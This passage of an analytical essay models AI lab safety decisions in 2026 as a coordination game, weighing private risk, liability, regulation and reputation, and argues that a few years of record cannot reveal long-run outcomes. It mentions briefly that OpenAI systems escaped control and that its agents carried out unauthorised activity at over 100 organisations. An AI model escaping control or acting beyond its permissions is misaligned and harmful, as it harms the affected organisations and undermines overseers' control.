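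One objection in the post is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Another is that the company kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models followed on 9 November. A lab can release finished models while delaying the next one, so these releases do not prove that Anthropic was racing. The case shows why it is hard to place a real lab in one of the model's two categories.

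The November delay is surprising because Anthropic had justified its February policy by arguing that it could not promise to hold back alone, yet it then held back without waiting for its rivals. It may have been willing to do so because six weeks is a much smaller commitment than an open-ended pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead loses only about 1.5% by slowing down alone. The delay may also be an attempt to start a shift towards safety.

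Amodei describes a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this works best for a leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and a rival's interest in a practice does not mean the rival has adopted it.

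### Other explanations for the same conduct

Labs might be cautious for reasons that have little to do with whether their rivals are. Their own accidents could harm them, courts or regulators could punish them, and careless conduct could cost them staff and customers. Suppose that such reasons reduce a racing lab's payoff by x in the running game, whatever its rivals do. A lone racer then earns 8 − x, a racer among racers earns 4 − x, and the switching threshold becomes

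p* = (4 − x)/6

If x is below 1, racing is still risk-dominant. Between 1 and 4, safe is risk-dominant, but a race can still continue once it has started. Above 4, a lab does best to be safe even if every rival races. Competition for staff has the same effect on the threshold, because the formula is unchanged if each safe lab gains x from a racing rival and the rival loses x.

Private risk, liability, regulation and reputation can therefore replace the coordination explanation only if their effects are large. If the effects are moderate, they help determine which convention prevails. No one has measured them, but the events of 2026 give some indication of which reasons influenced developers.

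**Private risk** fits OpenAI's pauses well. Both began after its own systems had escaped control, and the September pause ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs. Neither decision visibly depended on what other labs were doing. A lab that feared another escape might have stopped for 11 days even without rivals.

Liability may have added to this. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and could face claims from any that suffered losses. Anthropic had legal reasons to be careful about what it disclosed before its shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's investor filing had already mentioned a training delay of more than a month, and reasons that some delay probably did occur because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

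**Regulation** makes some practices compulsory, but the clauses about rivals are in voluntary documents. OpenAI covers legal duties, such as those under the European Union's AI Act, in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its policy in other documents. Laws may explain why labs continue to write risk reports, but they do not explain why a lab would promise to delay if its competitors were careful. Expected laws are harder to rule out as an explanation. Siegler wrote in August that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, and a lab that expected this might have slowed down early to influence the rules.

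Tech Trenches favours reputation as the explanation for Anthropic's announcement in November. The company's shares rose by about 7% that morning, but the post does not attribute the rise to the essay, because the shares were also about to join several global indexes, which forces some funds to buy them. Reputation also fits the "Race to the Top", in which safety practices spread because job candidates notice them.

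Two kinds of evidence could separate these explanations. The first is how a lab behaves in private. Reputation rewards only what outsiders can see, whereas a lab's own exposure to accidents also gives it a reason to be careful in private, so embedded evaluators could compare the practices a lab advertises with those it does not. The second is how labs behave after x falls. If the incidents of 2026 raised x for a year and people then forgot about them, a lab that had been safe only because of x would return to racing. Labs in a safety convention would probably stay safe for years after x had fallen back to zero, as they would after a temporary fine.

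For now, the wording of the policies is the best evidence that labs see their situation as a coordination game. Anthropic says it will be safer if its rivals are, and both companies say their clauses should help prevent a race to the bottom. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators also suggests this, although one lab's example would not change another's best reply in the running game. Either the evaluators were a small enough burden to be worth having even if few other labs had them, or OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting them. Private risk explains what the labs have done, especially OpenAI's pauses, at least as well as a coordination game does.

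### Why a few years cannot reveal the long-run shares

Estimating a stationary distribution requires a record with many switches between conventions. Counting from Anthropic's first policy, the record covers a little over three years by the end of 2026. In the five-lab chain with a 5% mistake rate, a group that starts out safe has about a 25% chance of reaching a racing majority in that time, and a group that starts out racing has less than a 4% chance of reaching a safe majority. In either case, the record would most likely contain no switches.

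A record without a switch is weak evidence of how long a convention lasts. Even if the labs had clearly been in a safety convention for the whole period, the usual 95% standard would rule out only average lifetimes shorter than about 13 months. An average of two years or of two hundred years would still be possible.

The long-run shares depend on the ratio of the collapse rate to the recovery rate. Estimating that ratio to within a factor of two would require observing about 16 collapses and 16 recoveries. In the five-lab chain, going from all-safe to all-racing and back takes about 238 years on average, so observing 16 of each would take about 3,800 years.

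Real events are also less informative than the same number of switches in the model, because they are not independent. The July incident led to OpenAI's August pause and was one of Amodei's two reasons for writing his September essay, which prompted the other labs' endorsements. Treating these as separate decisions in favour of safety would count the same incident several times. If the accident had been different, or had not happened, the labs might have acted very differently that autumn.

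The calculation also assumes that payoffs and mistake rates stay the same. During 2026, AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors, governments proposed new rules, and Anthropic went public, warning investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Any of these changes could move the switching threshold. A longer record would contain more switches, but it would also mix periods when the labs were playing different games.
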